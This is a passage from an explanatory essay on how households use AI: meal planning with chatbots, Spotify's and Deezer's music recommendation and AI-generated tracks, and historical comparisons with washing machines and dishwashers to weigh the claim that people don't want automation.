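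The time saved is also modest. If the mother normally spends 30 minutes on Sunday planning five dinners and writing the shopping list, she might instead spend five minutes describing the week to a chatbot, five reading its suggestions, and five checking the cupboard and swapping two dinners. That would save her 15 minutes, worth $3.75 at $15 an hour. Somebody would still have to cook the five dinners, which takes more than four and a half hours at 55 minutes each.

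If she would otherwise have repeated last week's five dinners, planning would have taken her almost no time. In that case, using the chatbot adds 15 minutes but gives her more variety.

### How many people plan meals with AI

In March 2026, PYMNTS surveyed 2,111 American adults for *The New AI Handshake* (2026). Of those who had used AI for at least one personal task, 26.6% had used it to plan meals or grocery lists. That was the fifth most common of 54 activities, and 2.7 percentage points higher than the previous autumn. Use of AI for household logistics rose by 2.8 points over the same period.

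The 26.6% leaves out people who don't use AI for personal tasks. PYMNTS counts 37% of iPhone users and 49% of Android users as non-users, so the share of all adults is probably about 15%.

Parents seem to plan meals with AI more often. *AI and Parenting*, from Lurie Children's Hospital in Chicago, reports an April 2026 survey of 1,004 American parents. It found that 81% had used AI to help with parenting and 49% had used it for meal planning or grocery lists, the most common use after health information. If the 49% counts only parents who had used AI, it comes to about 40% of all the parents surveyed.

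Estimates for shoppers in general range more widely. *From Smartphones to AI* (Markenson, 2026) reports that 53% of 1,518 grocery shoppers surveyed in January had used AI for at least one food-related need, but that figure covers much more than planning, including checking nutrition facts and finding the best prices. The Harris poll that Instacart paid for in June found only 8% using AI for meal planning or grocery shopping. Someone who once asked a chatbot for a recipe might say yes to the first survey and no to the second.

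AI is also far from replacing other sources of recipes. According to PPC Land's *Food blogs beat AI for recipes*, 12% of American home cooks get recipe ideas from AI, compared with 48% from food blogs and websites, 40% from YouTube and 27% from printed cookbooks. The food blog Inspired Taste ran the study and had an obvious interest in the result, but even cookbooks came out well ahead of AI.

In Salesforce's *Consumers Are Ready for AI Agents. Are Businesses?*, 43% of consumers, and 61% of Generation Z, were interested in agents that create healthy meal plans and order the groceries. Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, gives neither a date nor a sample size for the figure. The question combined planning with ordering, so some people who said yes may have wanted only the plan. Only 24% were comfortable with agents shopping for them.

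*Automation vs Agency*, by the consultancy The Hartman Group, found a smaller difference between recipes and shopping, with 58% of consumers interested in AI that creates or personalises recipes and 51% in AI that automates their grocery shopping. The milder wording may again explain why the shopping figure is twice Salesforce's.

### Why people ask for plans but hand over little

Meal planning can be a common use of AI even if people delegate little, because they mostly ask for advice. A free chatbot can suggest five dinners without a bank card, a shop's cooperation or access to anyone's account, and ignoring an awful suggestion takes only a few seconds. People also need a new dinner every day, so they have far more chances to ask about dinner than about buying a vacuum cleaner.

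A parent who hands over the planning would have to accept dinners she hasn't seen. That saves her perhaps ten more minutes a week, but cooking again after her daughter refuses one dinner could easily take longer than that. Letting the assistant place the grocery order adds other risks, such as bad substitutions. For people who enjoy cooking, choosing the dish may be part of the pleasure.

Many people also want to make decisions themselves. Salesforce surveyed 2,552 American consumers for *These Are the 4 Personas Shaping Consumer Demand for Agentic AI* and sorted them into four types. The Letter Two's *4 Types of Consumers* (2025) reports that the largest group, 43%, wanted an agent to explain the options in detail so they could decide with confidence. A smaller group, 22%, wanted help with both decisions and tasks to make life less stressful.

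### Do people keep using meal planners?

No published trial appears to have followed families using an AI dinner planner for several weeks. The closest studies tested diet apps, which people also have to open several times a week.

Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, gave 81 people a chatbot that commented on their food diaries for seven weeks. One group received fixed messages and another received the same messages reworded by a language model. A third group also got a model's advice on problems such as eating under stress. In every group, the number of messages people sent fell by more than half, from 23–28 in the first week to 10–13 in the last. The language models made no consistent difference to people's diet, mood or use of the chatbot.

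Participants used the chatbot less even though they received a weekly voucher for taking part. They still opened it on four or five days a week, but the researchers had asked them to use it at least five times. The trial took place in 2024 with a small model that today's assistants far outperform. For safety reasons, the researchers stopped the chatbot from recommending meals, which users asked for at the end. The drop in use may therefore reflect a dull product more than a lack of interest in help with food.

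Two smaller studies had better results. In *DietGlance* (2025), 16 people used an AI diet assistant for four weeks, and several found its chatbot helpful for planning meals. Use held steady, averaging 38 sessions of about six minutes each. That is nearly an hour a week, which is a lot for a tool meant to save time. In *SnappyMeal* (2025), all six participants kept using a food-logging app for 21 days, and four of them logged their meals every day. The participants were a "tech-savvy cohort", and people who volunteer to test an app are usually more patient with it than a tired parent would be.

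The Lurie survey offers some evidence that parents keep using AI outside research studies. Of the parents who had used AI for parenting, 43% did so weekly and 15% daily. But these figures cover uses from homework to fevers, so they don't show how many parents used AI to plan a second week of dinners.

People would also stop using a planner if its plans were poor. *ChatGPT‐4o for Weight Management* found that the model's plans generally had enough protein, carbohydrate, fat and fibre, but often too much saturated fat and too little calcium, potassium and vitamin B1. The plans hardly changed when researchers entered a different weight or activity level. In *Diet Quality and Caloric Accuracy in AI-Generated Diet Plans*, several chatbots' weight-loss plans scored fairly well overall but worst on the balance of nutrients. *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared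 to dietitians in adolescents* found that five chatbots' three-day plans for teenagers underestimated nutrient intake compared with a dietitian's.

These studies used older models and judged whole diets against expert standards. Without a chatbot, the family would repeat last week's five dinners rather than see a dietitian, and nobody has checked those dinners for calcium either. The lack of variation in the chatbots' plans matters more than missing nutrients, since variety is most of what the mother would gain.

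If an AI assistant suggested a dinner containing gluten to someone who can't eat it, not everyone would catch the mistake. Markenson reports that 18% of shoppers who use AI always verify its answers, while 35% rarely or never do. Parents are more careful with parenting advice, which half of Lurie's respondents always double-check. Most recipes carry little risk, so checking them less makes sense, except in households with a serious allergy.

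### The hidden work

Anne-Marie Slaughter, who runs the think tank New America, and Avni Patel Thompson, who founded a company that makes an AI assistant for parents, argue in Project Syndicate that caring for a family is an "iceberg" problem because most of the work is hidden. They say an assistant that handles only the visible part would do little to relieve the person responsible. Their example is a child's soccer season. Software can turn the team's schedule into calendar entries, but a parent still has to find the field, note the jersey colour, sign up for snack duty and work out who will go to the match when both parents are busy.

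In *Labor and Love*, Daminger reports using ChatGPT to plan meals for groups with different diets, and expects household AI to do impressive things. But instructing an assistant is itself mental work, and people's rules have exceptions. For example, someone who never takes meetings before 11 may make an exception for a colleague abroad. Daminger therefore expects AI to change the kind of thinking people do at home more than the amount. It could be an excellent helper, but it could not decide what is worth doing, because that depends on understanding and caring about the people in the family.

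How much hidden work remains depends partly on how often the facts change. The family has to explain its diets only once to an assistant that stores them, but details like the cabbage and Friday's guest change every week, and often nobody has written them down. Better assistants would shorten the five minutes the mother spends describing the week, but she would probably still have to describe some of it.

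Even so, the claim that handling the visible part helps little seems too strong. In the Lurie survey, two in three parents said AI had reduced their mental load, and parents estimated that it saved them 58 minutes a week on average. At $15 an hour, that time is worth $14.50 a week, much more than the $5 a month that people typically offered to pay for an automated household task. However, these are parents' own impressions, and nobody measured the time saved.

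One mother found an assistant worth the time it took to instruct. In The Persistent's *Alexa, How Do I Stop This Meltdown?*, Burgess needed a week of frequent use to set up Motion, a planning app. She still spends about half an hour a week telling it her appointments and goals, but calls it a game changer. She uses the app for work as well as home, so not all of that benefit is a lighter household load.

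A plan can also reduce some of the hidden work. In a survey reported by Columbia Gorge News, 85% of respondents said they thought about what to make for dinner even when they weren't cooking or planning. If five dinners are settled on Sunday, the mother has less reason to wonder on Tuesday about Thursday's dinner. That relief could be worth more to her than the 15 minutes, even though the assistant did only the visible part of the work.

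### Assistants that speak first

To take over the anticipating, an assistant would have to raise things unprompted, such as asking on Saturday whether the cabbage is still good. It would also need to see a lot of the family's life, including calendars, messages and perhaps the inside of the fridge.

In the PYMNTS survey, 41% of respondents preferred AI that they go to when they want it, 36% preferred AI that brings them information automatically, and the rest had no preference. Among the first group, 74.1% wanted control over when AI is involved, 56.1% didn't want it monitoring their activity or data, and only 20% doubted that it would get things right. Better suggestions alone would therefore probably not persuade most of them to switch to the automatic kind.

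Among people who wanted AI to come to them, 51.5% gave saving time as a reason and 30.8% said it would handle the mental load of remembering. The second group is about 11% of everyone surveyed, which is fewer than the research on mothers might suggest, but the sample included many people without young children.

The heaviest users were much more likely than light users to prefer proactive AI (55% versus 18%). It is unclear whether the heavy use or the preference came first.

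A few households already use AI much more extensively. Axios' *AI moves into family life* (2026) describes Jesse Genet, a former startup chief executive with a blended family of seven children. Genet's AI agents shop for groceries, help run the homeschooling schedule and handle legal and financial paperwork. With seven children, Genet has far more to organise than most parents, and a former startup chief executive probably finds agents easier to set up.

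### Who tells the assistant

An assistant can also change how a couple shares the work. Altman and Humberd (2023) argue that AI could reduce women's mental load even when someone else in the house is the one using it. UMass Lowell gives the example of a father who asks ChatGPT for activities to do with the children instead of interrupting their mother at work.

An assistant could also give a mother another thing to manage, if she is the one who sets it up, answers its questions and corrects its plans. Axios' *AI is triaging mothers' hidden labor* (2025) raises the possibility that handing the planning to software excuses male partners from sharing it. Julia Freeland Fisher, an education researcher quoted in the article, thinks AI can be a way of telling mothers that no social or material support is coming.

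Research on children's homework suggests that AI tools could leave one parent with most of the work. *Division of Labor and Collaboration Between Parents in Family Education* (2026) found that mothers did most of the planning and monitoring, and that AI designers rarely consider this work. According to *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026), tools for learning at home generally rely on parents to review the AI's output or make the final decision. It is still unclear whether such tools concentrate the work in one parent or help couples share it.

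Parents disagree about how much AI helps. Sarah Dooley, who teaches mothers to use it, told Axios that AI was like a third adult supporting the household. Jane Alexander, who is building an AI product for parents, was frustrated that AI couldn't do the dishes or vacuum. In the Lurie survey, 16% of parents felt guilty about using AI for parenting and 33% thought other parents would judge them for it.

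An assistant helps much more with planning family dinners if both parents use it. If the father tells it himself that he will be late on Wednesday, the mother doesn't have to ask him, remember the answer or pass it on.

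## Choosing music

People let software choose their music far more readily than they let it buy their food. Spotify, the largest music streaming service, had 788 million monthly users in autumn 2026, of whom 306 million paid, according to *Spotify Q3 2026* (Houghton, 2026). Software probably chooses at least some of the music that most of them hear. This readiness is surprising because music is a matter of taste, many people see their favourite bands as part of who they are, and people in Castelo's experiments trusted algorithms less with matters of opinion.

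### A bad song costs one tap

Suppose the couple play music for an hour while they cook and eat, which is about 17 songs. If software picks the songs and they skip four, at ten seconds each, they lose 40 seconds, worth about 17 cents at $15 an hour. Checking the choices takes no extra time, because they do it by listening, which they wanted to do anyway. They also have nothing to return, since they haven't bought anything.

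Hardly anyone picks all 17 songs by hand, which would take over four minutes at 15 seconds each, or about $1 worth of time. Putting on a favourite album takes 15 seconds and fills most of the hour, much as a saved basket covers most of a grocery reorder. The software's benefit is that it suggests songs the couple wouldn't have thought of.

Skipping a song also gives the software feedback. If the family gets the wrong detergent, someone has to notice, complain and return it. When the father skips a song, the service records that and can play fewer songs like it, so he corrects its choices without meaning to.

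Some mistakes last longer. If a kitchen speaker runs on the father's account, his daughter's favourite songs count as his, and he may find them in his recommendations for weeks. In September 2026, Spotify began letting parents keep children's and family music out of their recommendations. In *Spotify's newest feature has been on my Apple Music wishlist for years*, Christoffel (2026) thinks every parent has probably asked for this.

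### How software picks a song

Most services combine several kinds of information. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) describes how Spotify did this in 2019.

Spotify trained a model on more than 850 million playlists, most of them made by users. The model learned to predict a missing song from the songs around it, and in the process gave each song a position on a kind of map with 40 dimensions. Songs that often share playlists end up close together, as "Yesterday" by the Beatles and John Lennon's "Imagine" do.

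A song released this morning isn't in any playlists yet. Services can decide where it fits by analysing features of the recording itself, such as its tempo and instruments.

Next, the system can average the positions of the songs a listener has played to get a point that represents their taste. Songs near that point are good candidates. Another model can then rank them by estimating how likely the listener is to play each one to the end. These estimates change as the listener skips and saves songs.

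A conversational assistant also lets people describe the occasion. The father's listening history contains plenty of loud guitar music, but no record that it is raining, that his parents are coming to dinner or that one of them is hard of hearing. He can now ask for calm music from the 1960s that won't drown out conversation. Spotify (2026) describes this as a shift from inferring what people want through skips and saves to letting them say it in their own words.

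### How much of the listening software chooses

No streaming company appears to have published a recent figure for the share of listening chosen by software. When Spotify listed its shares in 2018, it told investors that it programmed about 31% of all listening, up from less than 20% two years earlier, so listeners chose most of what they heard. The 31% included playlists made by Spotify's human editors, so software chose a smaller share.

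The line between the listener's choices and the service's is also blurry. Anderson and colleagues count a song as the listener's choice if it comes from a search, the listener's own collection or another user's playlist. Personalised playlists, editors' playlists and automatic radio stations count as the service's choice. But a listener may have found the songs in their collection through a recommendation years ago, and someone who asks for "Imagine" and leaves the music running for 16 more songs has chosen only one of the 17.

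Radio stations were choosing people's music long before software did, and have done so for about a century. *Follow the Guides* (2021), a study of users of the French streaming service Deezer, compared their listening with what popular French radio stations played over the same period. The stations usually repeated songs more than the listeners did, but often played more songs by less popular artists. People who now let software choose may be using it in place of the radio, rather than giving up choosing that they enjoyed.

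### Does software narrow people's taste?

If software always plays songs similar to the ones a person already likes, that person might hear less and less variety. Anderson and colleagues, who worked at Spotify, tested this with about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million subscribers in the first 28 days of July 2019.

They measured how spread out each person's songs were on the map. If person u played song j a total of wⱼ times, and sⱼ is the song's position, then

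μ = Σwⱼsⱼ / Σwⱼ

score(u) = Σwⱼ cos(sⱼ, μ) / Σwⱼ

Here μ is the person's average position. The cosine is 1 when a song lies in the same direction as that average and lower when it lies further away, so lower scores mean more variety. Someone who divides their listening time equally between two songs 20 degrees apart scores 0.98. If the songs are 120 degrees apart, the score is 0.5, which is about typical for active listeners.

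Anderson and colleagues scored how varied each person's listening was, separately for the music they chose and the music Spotify chose. For the vast majority, the music they chose was more varied. People whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 also shifted towards their own collections and playlists and away from every kind of listening that Spotify programmed.

People who listened to more varied music were more likely to keep a subscription or buy one. Among the least active subscribers, those with the narrowest listening were 30 percentage points more likely than the average subscriber to have left a year later, compared with 5 points for those with the broadest. Among the most active users of the free version, the broadest listeners were 35 points more likely to become paying subscribers than the narrowest.

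The researchers claim only an association, and none of this shows that recommendations narrow anyone's taste. People may turn on an automatic station when they want more of the same and search when they want something else. Keen music fans may both listen widely and keep their subscriptions.

One randomised experiment included 540,000 users of Spotify's free version who played its playlists of hits from a particular decade. For a week, Spotify ordered the songs by popularity, by closeness to the listener's taste, or by a trained model's prediction. The table shows the changes in how many songs people played and skipped.

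| Comparison | Listeners | Songs played | Songs skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to taste instead of popularity | Broad taste | +10.0% | +4.7% |
| | Narrow taste | +25.7% | +2.9% |
| Trained model instead of closeness to taste | Broad taste | +1.8% | +0.9% |
| | Narrow taste | +1.3% | −9.8% |

Software that chooses songs based on a listener's taste is therefore better than a chart of hits, especially for people who like one sort of music. But the experiment compared three ways for software to choose, and none of the participants chose their own songs.

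*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) offers better evidence of cause and effect, from an experiment with podcasts on Spotify. Some users got podcast recommendations based on their music history, and others got podcasts that were popular with people of similar age and gender. The personal recommendations raised podcast listening by 29% but made each person's listening about 12% less varied. *Shifting Consumption towards Diverse Content on Music Streaming Platforms* (Hansen, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) reports the same trade-off in music, where recommendation models that satisfied listeners better offered less variety.

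People can each listen to a narrower range of music without all hearing the same songs. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people who took up Spotify became less alike in what they played, once the researchers accounted for the larger choice of music. The effect was stronger for heavy users.

Anderson and colleagues put songs picked by software and songs picked by a service's editors in the same category, so their result isn't purely about software. *Follow the Guides* separated the two on Deezer and found that they might have opposite effects on variety, depending on the type of listener.

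### Music in the background and music as a pursuit

Whether narrow listening is a loss depends on what the music is for. A father heating soup wants something pleasant that he doesn't have to think about, so more of the same suits him. A mother might spend an evening working through everything a jazz pianist recorded in 1959, and software that played her a mixture of similar songs would defeat her purpose.

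But even devoted listeners hand over some of the work. Platformer's *How a new AI tool fixed my single biggest problem with Spotify* describes a journalist who used to rate songs from one to five stars in iTunes, which could then list the four- and five-star songs not played in the past few months. Spotify had nothing like it until it introduced Prompted Playlist, which builds a playlist from a written description. The journalist ignored the suggested descriptions and used the tool to recreate the old system.

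The journalist resembles the keen bakers who would borrow a machine to knead but not to bake. The journalist sets the rule for what deserves another hearing, and the software does the searching. This suggests that caring a great deal about music is no obstacle to delegating, as long as the software follows the listener's own rules.

Spotify markets the feature to everyone else as a way to avoid effort. Dataconomy quotes Spotify's head of music curation, J.J. Italiano, as saying that people don't always have the time or energy to keep building playlists as their mood changes.

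### AI DJs, written requests and tired listeners

Spotify's AI DJ picks songs for a subscriber and talks between them in a synthetic voice. It had 94 million users in April 2026, about a third of the service's 293 million subscribers, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify Co-CEOs outline AI ambitions and more on Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026). Spotify said the DJ was behind "billions of hours" of listening, but didn't give the period or say how often people used it. Two billion hours would be only about 21 hours per user.

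Prompted Playlist is newer. Spotify's *You're in Control* announced a trial in New Zealand from 11 December 2025, and subscribers in the United States and Canada began to get the feature in January. By the autumn of 2026 American subscribers also had a trial version of Taste Profile, which shows them the service's profile of their taste and lets them edit it, as Houghton reports. Eligible subscribers can also use it to describe what they want to hear next, according to Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026).

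These features are partly an answer to boredom. Volvoikar (2026), in *Spotify's Prompted Playlist Puts You in Charge of the Algorithm*, recommends the tool to anyone who feels that Spotify keeps playing the same ten songs. The complaint makes sense because a model that predicts which songs a person will finish tends to favour familiar ones. Someone who is mildly bored while washing up may not bother to skip a song, so the service counts it as a success. It isn't clear how many people feel this way.

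Spotify's evidence on satisfaction is favourable but limited. It reports that its newer taste model led people to save 9% more of the songs that play automatically after their own selection ends. Saving a song is better evidence than a survey answer because it means the listener wants to hear the song again. But a 9% rise could mean going from 100 saves in every 10,000 songs to 109. Spotify also cites a study in which it ranked first among major platforms for time well spent, but that ranking doesn't show whether people prefer the songs they choose or the songs Spotify chooses for them.

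A change at Spotify suggests that some listeners want to choose songs themselves. Until September 2025, people using the free version on a phone could only shuffle playlists and albums, so software decided which song came next. Spotify then let them search for a song and play it. Its co-chief executive, Alex Norström, told investors that the number of days on which free users opened the app had risen by a "step change" that far exceeded expectations, though he gave no figure. This is a rare case in which a company gave users back a choice that software had been making.

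The same person may want to choose some songs and not others. The father, for example, may want to choose the first song and be glad not to choose the next 16. A service that never let him choose would annoy him, as would one that made him pick every song.

### Music made by software

Wanting AI to choose songs is different from wanting AI-generated songs. A listener could welcome an AI DJ that plays only human musicians, or search for an AI-generated song by name.

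*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, but that they accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams. Daily uploads of AI tracks had grown from about 10,000 in early 2025. Their share of streams was already 1% to 3% in April 2026, when The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reported around 75,000 uploads a day.

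AI music's small share of streams overstates its audience. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means that someone uses software to play their own tracks and collect the royalties. If that is still true, real people's streams of AI music make up as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Because AI tracks are cheap to make, the number uploaded is very weak evidence of what people want to hear.

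Deezer also labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, so listeners mostly have to look for them. Under those rules, AI tracks would likely get a low share of streams even if many people would enjoy them. However, Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, looked for a new genre or a younger audience taking to AI music, and told Michigan Public (2025) that there was no sign of either.

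Spotify was slower to act, and dpa reported in April that AI-generated bands were getting millions of streams there without listeners being told. It has since begun to label AI-generated artists and leave their music out of recommended playlists, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges* (2026). *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Spotify had dropped more than 50 million AI and spam tracks from its recommendations within a year. A few million streams is a small audience on a service with hundreds of millions of users, but it shows that some people will listen to AI music when a service doesn't restrict it.

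Most people can't tell AI songs from human ones. In October 2025, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries for Deezer and played them two AI songs and one by humans. About 97% failed to tell which was which. If they had to judge each song separately, guessing would have got all three right one time in eight, so people did worse than chance, perhaps because they mistook the AI songs for human ones.

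Listeners still care whether music is AI-generated, even though they can't hear the difference. In that survey, 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, 73% of streaming users wanted to know when a service was recommending it, and 45% wanted to filter it out. Their objection must be to where the music comes from or what it does to musicians' pay, so better-sounding AI songs won't remove it. Deezer has a commercial interest in the answers because it sells its detection software to other companies.

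Before the end of 2026, Deezer plans to add a switch that hides AI-generated tracks, albums and artists from search results. The number of people who use it will show how many of the 45% mind AI music enough to change a setting, though people who never search for AI music have little reason to use the switch, since Deezer already leaves such music out of their recommendations.

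## Whether low use means people do not want automation

People let software pick their songs, but few let it buy their food, and even fewer let it run any part of their household unsupervised. In April 2026 two writers at The Verge, a technology news site, argued that most people don't want their lives automated and that the technology industry hasn't noticed.

In *The People Do Not Yearn for Automation*, Nilay Patel criticises "software brain", the habit of seeing the world as a set of databases that code can control. Patel thinks this works for businesses, because software already does much of their work by repeatedly collecting, analysing and acting on data, but that home life is different. Patel has automated the lights, shades and heating at home in dozens of ways, but Apple, Google and Amazon have had little success in more than a decade of trying to interest ordinary people in doing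 the same.

In *Silicon Valley Has Forgotten What Normal People Want*, Elizabeth Lopatto argues that tech companies used to identify a need and fill it, but now invent a future and expect consumers to go along. Lopatto already owns several "robot servants", including a dishwasher and a dryer, and says a new one must offer at least as much value for money as the dishwasher.

Neither essay sets out its case step by step, but together they suggest four claims:

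1. Most of home life isn't a set of repeatable loops that software can run.
2. People would gain little from automating it.
3. So people who don't hand household tasks to AI are showing what they prefer.
4. Better assistants therefore won't create mass demand.

Patel doesn't go quite as far as the fourth claim, and grants that AI may prove useful to people over time. Both writers also accept that people use chatbots a great deal. Asking for advice is already common, so what needs explaining is the low use of assistants that carry out tasks.

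### Loops and light switches

Some household tasks repeat predictably, such as reordering detergent, and subscriptions already handle many of them. Today's assistants can also help with tasks that don't repeat. A smart home usually needs a rule for each event, such as turning on the lights at seven, but a chatbot can plan a single dinner around half a cabbage and a guest who can't eat nuts. Patel says computers should adapt to people, and an assistant that reads a photo of a handwritten shopping list comes closer to that than a smart home does.

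Patel's point about data is harder to answer. To act unprompted, an assistant needs to see a family's email, calendar and messages, which sit in separate systems. Patel says asking people to connect them all "freaks them out", and can't imagine a reward that would make it worthwhile. The PYMNTS survey partly supports this, since more than half of the people who preferred to start interactions with AI themselves didn't want it monitoring their activity or data. So the first claim is fairly strong for assistants that anticipate a family's needs, but weak for those that wait to be asked.

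Low use of smart home devices is poor evidence about whether people want other household tasks automated, because the devices save so little time. If pressing a light switch takes two seconds and someone does it ten times a day, automating it saves 2 minutes and 20 seconds a week, worth 58 cents at $15 an hour. People can ignore a saving that small without having any view on automation.

Some people who did pay for automation gave it up because it kept breaking. Lonsdale's *Smart Home Suckers* describes wealthy owners whose systems for lights, blinds and music ran perfectly when new, then failed repeatedly. People on their second or third house tear the system out and go back to wall switches. This is only an anecdote, but these owners wanted automation enough to pay for it.

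### The dishwasher as a standard

Suppose a dishwasher saves the family 20 minutes a day and costs $170 a year, including the machine, detergent and power. At $15 an hour, the time saved is worth $1,825 a year. In the basic example, handing over the weekly grocery shop was worth $104 a year, and planning dinners with a chatbot would save the mother $195 worth of time. Together, these are worth about a sixth as much as the time the dishwasher saves.

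Value for money also depends on price. The dishwasher returns nearly $11 for every dollar spent. ChatGPT Plus, at $240 a year, would return about $1.25 per dollar if the family used it only for those two tasks. But a free chatbot that plans dinners passes Lopatto's test even though it saves far less time.

Many people would like household machines to do more of the work. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, responds to a post, liked 88,000 times, complaining that somebody still has to carry the dishes to the dishwasher and put them away. The newsletter questions whether people really want robots to do everything. A like is even weaker evidence of demand than a survey answer, but the post suggests that people most want automation for physical tasks, such as carrying plates, that software can't do.

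Lopatto also argues that some tasks shouldn't be efficient. Planning a holiday is a pleasure, because it means reading about the place, asking friends who have been there and looking forward to it. Yet people in Wheeler and colleagues' survey wanted automation most for travel, which also made up over 40% of what agents spent through Stripe before the Black Friday sales. Perhaps people enjoy looking forward to a trip but dislike comparing baggage fees. Lopatto says anyone who wants to outsource the planning can already go on a cruise, but cruises show that plenty of people will hand over even a pleasant task to someone who does it well.

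The second claim is therefore mostly right about assistants as they are now. But the gains are small partly because assistants take effort to instruct and check. Friedman, who also thinks people don't want more AI, points to the effort of reading everything it produces and looking for errors and, in offices, of switching to and from another system. A better product would reduce this effort. If the effort explains low use, then low use is due to the product, which undermines the third claim.

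### Machines that nobody asked for

One reply to Patel is that people often don't know they want something until it exists. When the computer scientist Cal Newport endorsed Lopatto's essay in *Who Asked For This?*, a reader objected that nobody was asking for a thousand songs in their pocket until the iPod came out. Unzyme Laboratories, a company that published a reply to Patel, makes the same point about eyeglasses.

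Lopatto answers that the iPod did meet a need, because it was easier to carry than a CD player and a stack of CDs. That seems right, but it also supports the opposing view, since people can want to be rid of a burden without wanting any particular machine.

Nineteenth-century American housewives disliked laundry more than any other chore because it meant carrying and heating about fifty gallons of water, Scott (2020) explains in *“Forced selling”, domesticity, and the diffusion of washing-machines in inter-war America*. Inventors had built an electric washing machine by about 1908. Yet only 8% of American families had a washing machine in 1920, according to Econlife's *technology and the gender gap* (2014). In a 1929 survey of 100 Ford workers, which Cowan (1976) cites in *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home*, 49 had a washing machine, while 98 had an electric iron. By 1940, more households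 had a refrigerator than a washing machine, even though the refrigerator was newer and more expensive.

Scott gives two main reasons. Many office workers' families already paid a laundress or a commercial laundry to do nearly all of their washing. And the early machines removed most of the drudgery but saved little time, because the housewife had to stay and feed each item through a wringer between stages. A shopping agent that needs watching has the same weakness. A sceptic in 1925 who said that housewives didn't want machines to do their washing would have been right only about the machines then on sale.

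Dishwashers took even longer to become common. Works in Progress' *Inventing the dishwasher* dates the first American patent to 1850 and the first commercially successful design to Josephine Cochrane's patent of 1886. Cochrane intended her machine for households, but the buyers were mostly hotels and restaurants. It cost $350 in 1911, about $12,000 in today's money, and few homes had the electricity and piped hot water to run it. About 7% of American homes had a dishwasher in 1960, and 73% had one in 2020.

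Low ownership can have causes unrelated to what people want, as a comparison of countries shows. The figures are from Scott and Pavlisa's *Labor-saving durables, women's labor-force participation, and government macroeconomic policy* (2025).

| Country, 1959 | Refrigerators | Washing machines | Vacuum cleaners |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 98% | 93% | 73% |
| Switzerland | 50% | 55% | 80% |
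| England and Wales | 14.6% | 29.3% | 70.5% |
| Denmark | 23% | 9% | 69% |
| France | 18% | 19% | 22% |

Danes had few washing machines because apartment buildings usually provided shared ones. The British owned nearly as many vacuum cleaners as Americans, so they had no special dislike of labour-saving machines. But a washing machine cost £120 to £174, or 9 to 13 weeks' pay for a male manual worker, partly because the government taxed household appliances heavily to hold down spending. When prices and taxes fell in the 1970s, ownership rose much faster.

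### Where the comparison fails

Price explains less of the low use of AI assistants. A month of ChatGPT Plus costs less than an hour's pay for someone who earns $840 a week, and Muse is free. Neither requires rewiring a kitchen.

A grocery assistant also saves much less time than a washing machine did. *The Household Equipment Revolution* (Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner, 2024) describes a study of 12 American farm wives in 1945–46. For one of them, an electric washer, dryer, iron and water heater cut the time to wash a 38-pound load from about four hours to 41 minutes, and to iron it from four and a half hours to an hour and three-quarters. That saved about six hours, more than twenty times the 16 minutes that the family saves on a grocery shop in the basic example. If the washing machine spread slowly despite such savings, a grocery assistant could spread even more slowly, or never catch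 on.

The argument from history also relies on products that people ended up wanting, like washing machines, eyeglasses and iPods. Lopatto lists others that nobody had asked for and few people wanted later, such as the metaverse and a $400 juicer whose juice packs could be squeezed just as well by hand. In 1925 a washing machine and a useless gadget might both have had few buyers, so low early sales couldn't have shown which one people would come to want. A better guide is whether people already pay or struggle to get rid of the task. They did with laundry, but when it comes to planning dinner, many seem content to cook the same five meals.

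Bowden and Offer (1994) found in *Household Appliances and the Use of Time* that machines for entertainment spread faster than machines for housework in the United States and Britain from the 1920s on. Scott and Pavlisa attribute this partly to the whole family enjoying a television, while a washing machine mainly helped the wife, and husbands often had more say over spending. People's readiness to hand music to software fits this pattern. The pattern also means that people may be slow to hand over chores for reasons that have little to do with AI.

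### Less drudgery, similar hours

If a household appliance doesn't save time overall, its spread might be due more to advertising than to need. Ruth Schwartz Cowan, a historian of technology, found that housewives with appliances spent about as long on housework as those without them. In Oregon in 1928, farm wives worked 61 hours a week at home, while town wives, who were more likely to have electricity, worked 63.4. Another study, just after the Second World War, found that farm wives worked about 60 hours and women in large cities about 80.

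Cowan offers several reasons. Families probably changed their sheets and underwear more often. Mothers took on new tasks, such as sterilising bottles and driving children to music lessons. The number of paid servants fell from 98.9 per 1,000 Americans in 1900 to 58 in 1920, so one woman did what several people had done before. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the machines, because farm wives and city wives differed in many other ways.

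Adamopoulou and colleagues seem to contradict Cowan, reporting that the average American household spent 58 hours a week on cooking, laundry and cleaning in 1900 and 18 in 1975. Daminger, in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, shows that whether housework fell depends largely on what counts as housework. Time on the chores that machines made easier fell sharply. But the economist Valerie Ramey also counted shopping, managing money and caring for children, and found that household work per person rose by two hours over the century. Part of the dispute was hard to settle because neither side had direct data on which households owned the machines, as *Appliances and their impact* points out.

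The history suggests that people may adopt AI assistants to get more done rather than to gain free time, as the households that took up ChatGPT seem to have done. Evidence that assistants save little time therefore doesn't show that people won't want them.

Cowan's work also suggests that people's preferences about which tasks to keep can change. Before the First World War, American women's magazines treated housework as a trial to endure until a good servant came along. In the 1920s, the same magazines presented laundry as an expression of love, which made it hard to leave to a servant. Cowan later recognised that new advertising techniques might explain the guilt in these magazines better than any change in how women felt. Some tasks that seem too personal to hand to software today may seem ordinary in thirty years, and some ordinary tasks may come to seem personal.

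### Paying a person instead

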